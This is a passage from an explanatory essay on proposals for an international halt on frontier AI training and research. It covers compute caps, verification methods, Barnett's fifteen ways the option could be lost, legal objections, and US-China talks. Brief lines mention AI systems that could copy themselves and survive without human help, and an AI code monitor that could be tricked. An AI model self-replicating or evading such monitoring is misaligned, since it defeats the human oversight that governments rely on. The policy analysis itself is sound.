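The limit on cluster size supports the limit on training, because anyone using a small private cluster would need a long time to exceed the training cap. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A lower limit on cluster size would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

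The cap is strict by present standards. DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train V3 in 2024, and by the middle of 2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall the published ones, but no company could train a bigger successor.

Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that might help with a halt. It rates 15 as facing no technological hurdles and 8 as lacking even a working prototype, including chips that securely report their location. This is why the treaty would rely on inspectors at first. Tracking researchers is among the 15, but the ratings don't measure whether people would tolerate it.

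### Why a cap might last only months

Developers can improve AI by using more compute or by using better methods, and a cap on compute limits only the first. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train with today's methods, ten times what the treaty allows. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, somebody could train that model within the cap after 2.1 years. If they cut it sixtyfold each year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, somebody could do so in less than seven months. He concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for "more than a few months".

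Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. According to one estimate they use, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of normal progress. Somebody might also find an approach unlike present AI that needs very little compute, which would make a cap on training compute almost useless.

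The estimate of a few months is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. The historical rates come from years when companies were spending more and more on research and could test their ideas in very large training runs. A cap would end those tests, so progress would probably slow even if research stayed legal. Barnett and colleagues themselves suggested in 2025 that stopping the production of new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of a few months unless dangerous AI needs far more compute than the world has now. How long a cap would work depends on how far it is below the compute needed for dangerous AI, and nobody knows how much that is.

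### What inspectors could look for

A government that wanted to ban some AI research would have to find out whether its rivals were still doing it. Scher's June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions leaves open exactly which research to ban, but lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

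Researchers are the most promising source of evidence, because fairly few people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. If many leading researchers left their jobs for an unnamed government employer, other countries would probably notice. Researchers might also report a secret project, especially for a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

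Searching published papers would mostly catch people who broke the rules openly. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same for AI. But they could not treat a sudden lack of papers as a sign of secret work, as Flerov did in 1942 when he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, because a ban would make every AI researcher stop publishing at once.

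AI research is harder to detect from its use of chips than large training runs are, because many new methods began with experiments on fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. However, researchers would still need large clusters to test whether their ideas scale, and most of those would be under inspection. Inspectors could check the training code there for unfamiliar methods. They could also investigate any company whose model improved without an obvious reason.

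Companies that used to develop frontier models could stay in business by running their old ones, but they would have inspectors on site, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. An AI system could read all their code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. This would protect trade secrets better than letting foreign officials read everything, as long as nobody could trick the system.

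Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Several of the other checks are weak too. Lie detectors are unreliable, and having employees sign compliance statements would not stop a competent cheat. Tests of a finished model can't establish the full extent of what it can do.

A ban might still work fairly well if most researchers obeyed it. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the 2.1 years in the example above would become at least 21. Progress might not slow that much, because the researchers who carried on could be unusually able or have government backing. The paper reaches no firm conclusion on whether countries could verify a ban.

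### Fifteen ways to lose the option

A government that doesn't want a halt today might want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes fifteen developments that could make a halt harder or impossible by then, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible (4) | Owners get around the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection; nobody deters violations |
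| Difficult to reverse (6) | Governments lose track of existing chips; they can't track new ones; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; AI development or world power becomes more divided |
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Methods keep getting more efficient; a new approach makes training compute matter less; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases such a model; somebody releases an AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |

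Leaders who refuse to accept inspectors can change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties.

*Distributed training* means training one model on chips in many places. Newer methods let each site train for longer before sharing results, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Under the draft treaty, a cluster of 16 H100s would be small enough to escape routine monitoring, and it could perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year. Twenty such clusters could together reach 10<sup>25</sup> in that time if slow connections didn't reduce their output, though linking them would break the treaty's rules. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in each cluster, lowering the limit on cluster size or asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic.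 These responses may explain why Barnett rates the problem as difficult but not hopeless, even though researchers can't take back the methods they have published.

AI systems that do AI research belong in the last row. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm directly. Once somebody has trained such a model, others can't be sure every copy has been deleted. A ban on research works partly because skilled people are scarce and inspectors can talk to them. If a model could do their work, a secret project would need only the weights and some chips, and could run many copies at once. In June 2026 Scher wrote that people were still important to AI research but expected this to change substantially within several years.

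Ideas from automated research would still need testing, and specialists disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow that research. If a shortage would slow it a lot, controls on chips would still be useful after controls on people had failed. Monitoring AI systems would also raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists.

These ratings are an advocate's judgements, and no one has measured any of them. Some of Barnett's categories also cover very different situations. For example, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes that their wide spread might be effectively irreversible. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, limiting the number of chip factories and discouraging direct sales to small buyers. Someone less worried about AI might accept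 tracking chips as a sensible precaution but object to discouraging direct sales, because that would make many universities and small companies rent chips from large companies.

### Speech, surveillance and secret programmes

Restrictions on research would face legal trouble in the United States. Blocking publication in advance is called *prior restraint*, and American courts rarely allow it. The government backed down in both the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases before a final ruling, so it has no clear precedent for banning papers on AI. A treaty probably wouldn't solve this, because treaties can't override constitutional rights.

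Scher and colleagues reply that American law already makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created, and that the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose certain inventions. They also think officials could begin with funding and professional norms, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Biologists set a precedent in 1975, when they agreed at a conference at Asilomar, California, to avoid some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But these fields were much smaller than machine learning, whose basics are known to millions of people. A cap on enormous training runs would be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers, because it would regulate an industrial activity.

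The checks would also give governments new powers over scientists. Officials could follow researchers' careers, monitor their work computers and bring in foreign inspectors to question them. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That would be an extreme concentration of power, but it could happen only if somebody learned to control a superintelligence, which they doubt anyone will do soon, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

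A government might also sign the treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The draft tries to prevent this by giving inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the executive council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. China could so block an inspection of a Chinese site, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation in the Security Council. The draft also gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive military data centres, which are an obvious place to hide a project.

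Each country could still use its own spies and satellites, and a refused inspection would be a strong reason for suspicion. A country that cheated would also have to keep many people quiet. Countries would probably detect a large programme this way, but they could be much less sure of detecting a small one, and smaller programmes will start to matter if training becomes more efficient.

### Lost benefits and the cost of secrecy

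A halt that lasted decades would also prevent much good. People would keep the chatbots and coding tools they have, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But nobody could build more capable general-purpose models, which might be the best tools for medical research. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with the loss of the American lead, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Most people would probably agree if they believed the 10% figure. But it comes from experts' opinions, and someone who thinks the real chance is one in 10,000 could reasonably oppose a halt for the sake of new medicines.

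Secrecy also keeps knowledge from people who would use it to prevent harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they would soon have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders a lot if the result points to a fix that they can get most people to adopt. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders on balance, since the software's maker can send a repair to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research. For example, nobody can send out a repair that stops people from believing a convincing fake message.

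Their framework suits a single discovery with a foreseeable misuse. It is less useful for the gradual improvement of general methods, where the worry is what all the papers together make possible. But it shows that a blanket ban would hide some results that defenders need more than attackers do.

Safety researchers would have a similar problem. MIRI's halt can end only when their work has succeeded, but a better understanding of how models learn may also suggest better ways to train them. Officials would therefore have to review, and sometimes forbid, the kind of research the halt is meant to allow time for. Researchers could still study existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues consider this enough, because they think safety research needs time more than stronger models. Some AI companies hope to have more capable models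 do much of the safety research, and a halt would prevent that.

### Do the major governments want this?

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Some developers do want to slow down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Neither man asked governments to ban AI research for decades, and both companies would keep developing models under a plan like Amodei's.

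President Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development but said American authorities could intervene when necessary, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he also doesn't want to share the American lead with China. China's government has put more emphasis on keeping advanced systems under human control, but this is far from agreeing to stop building them.

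When President Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American text calls the subject "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

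In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said this work had begun. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of the topics he listed would limit training or research. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

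MIRI's researchers would work toward their treaty in stages, starting with measures that build trust. A working incident channel could be one of those measures. The September agreement did not settle details such as which agencies would run the channel and what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share.
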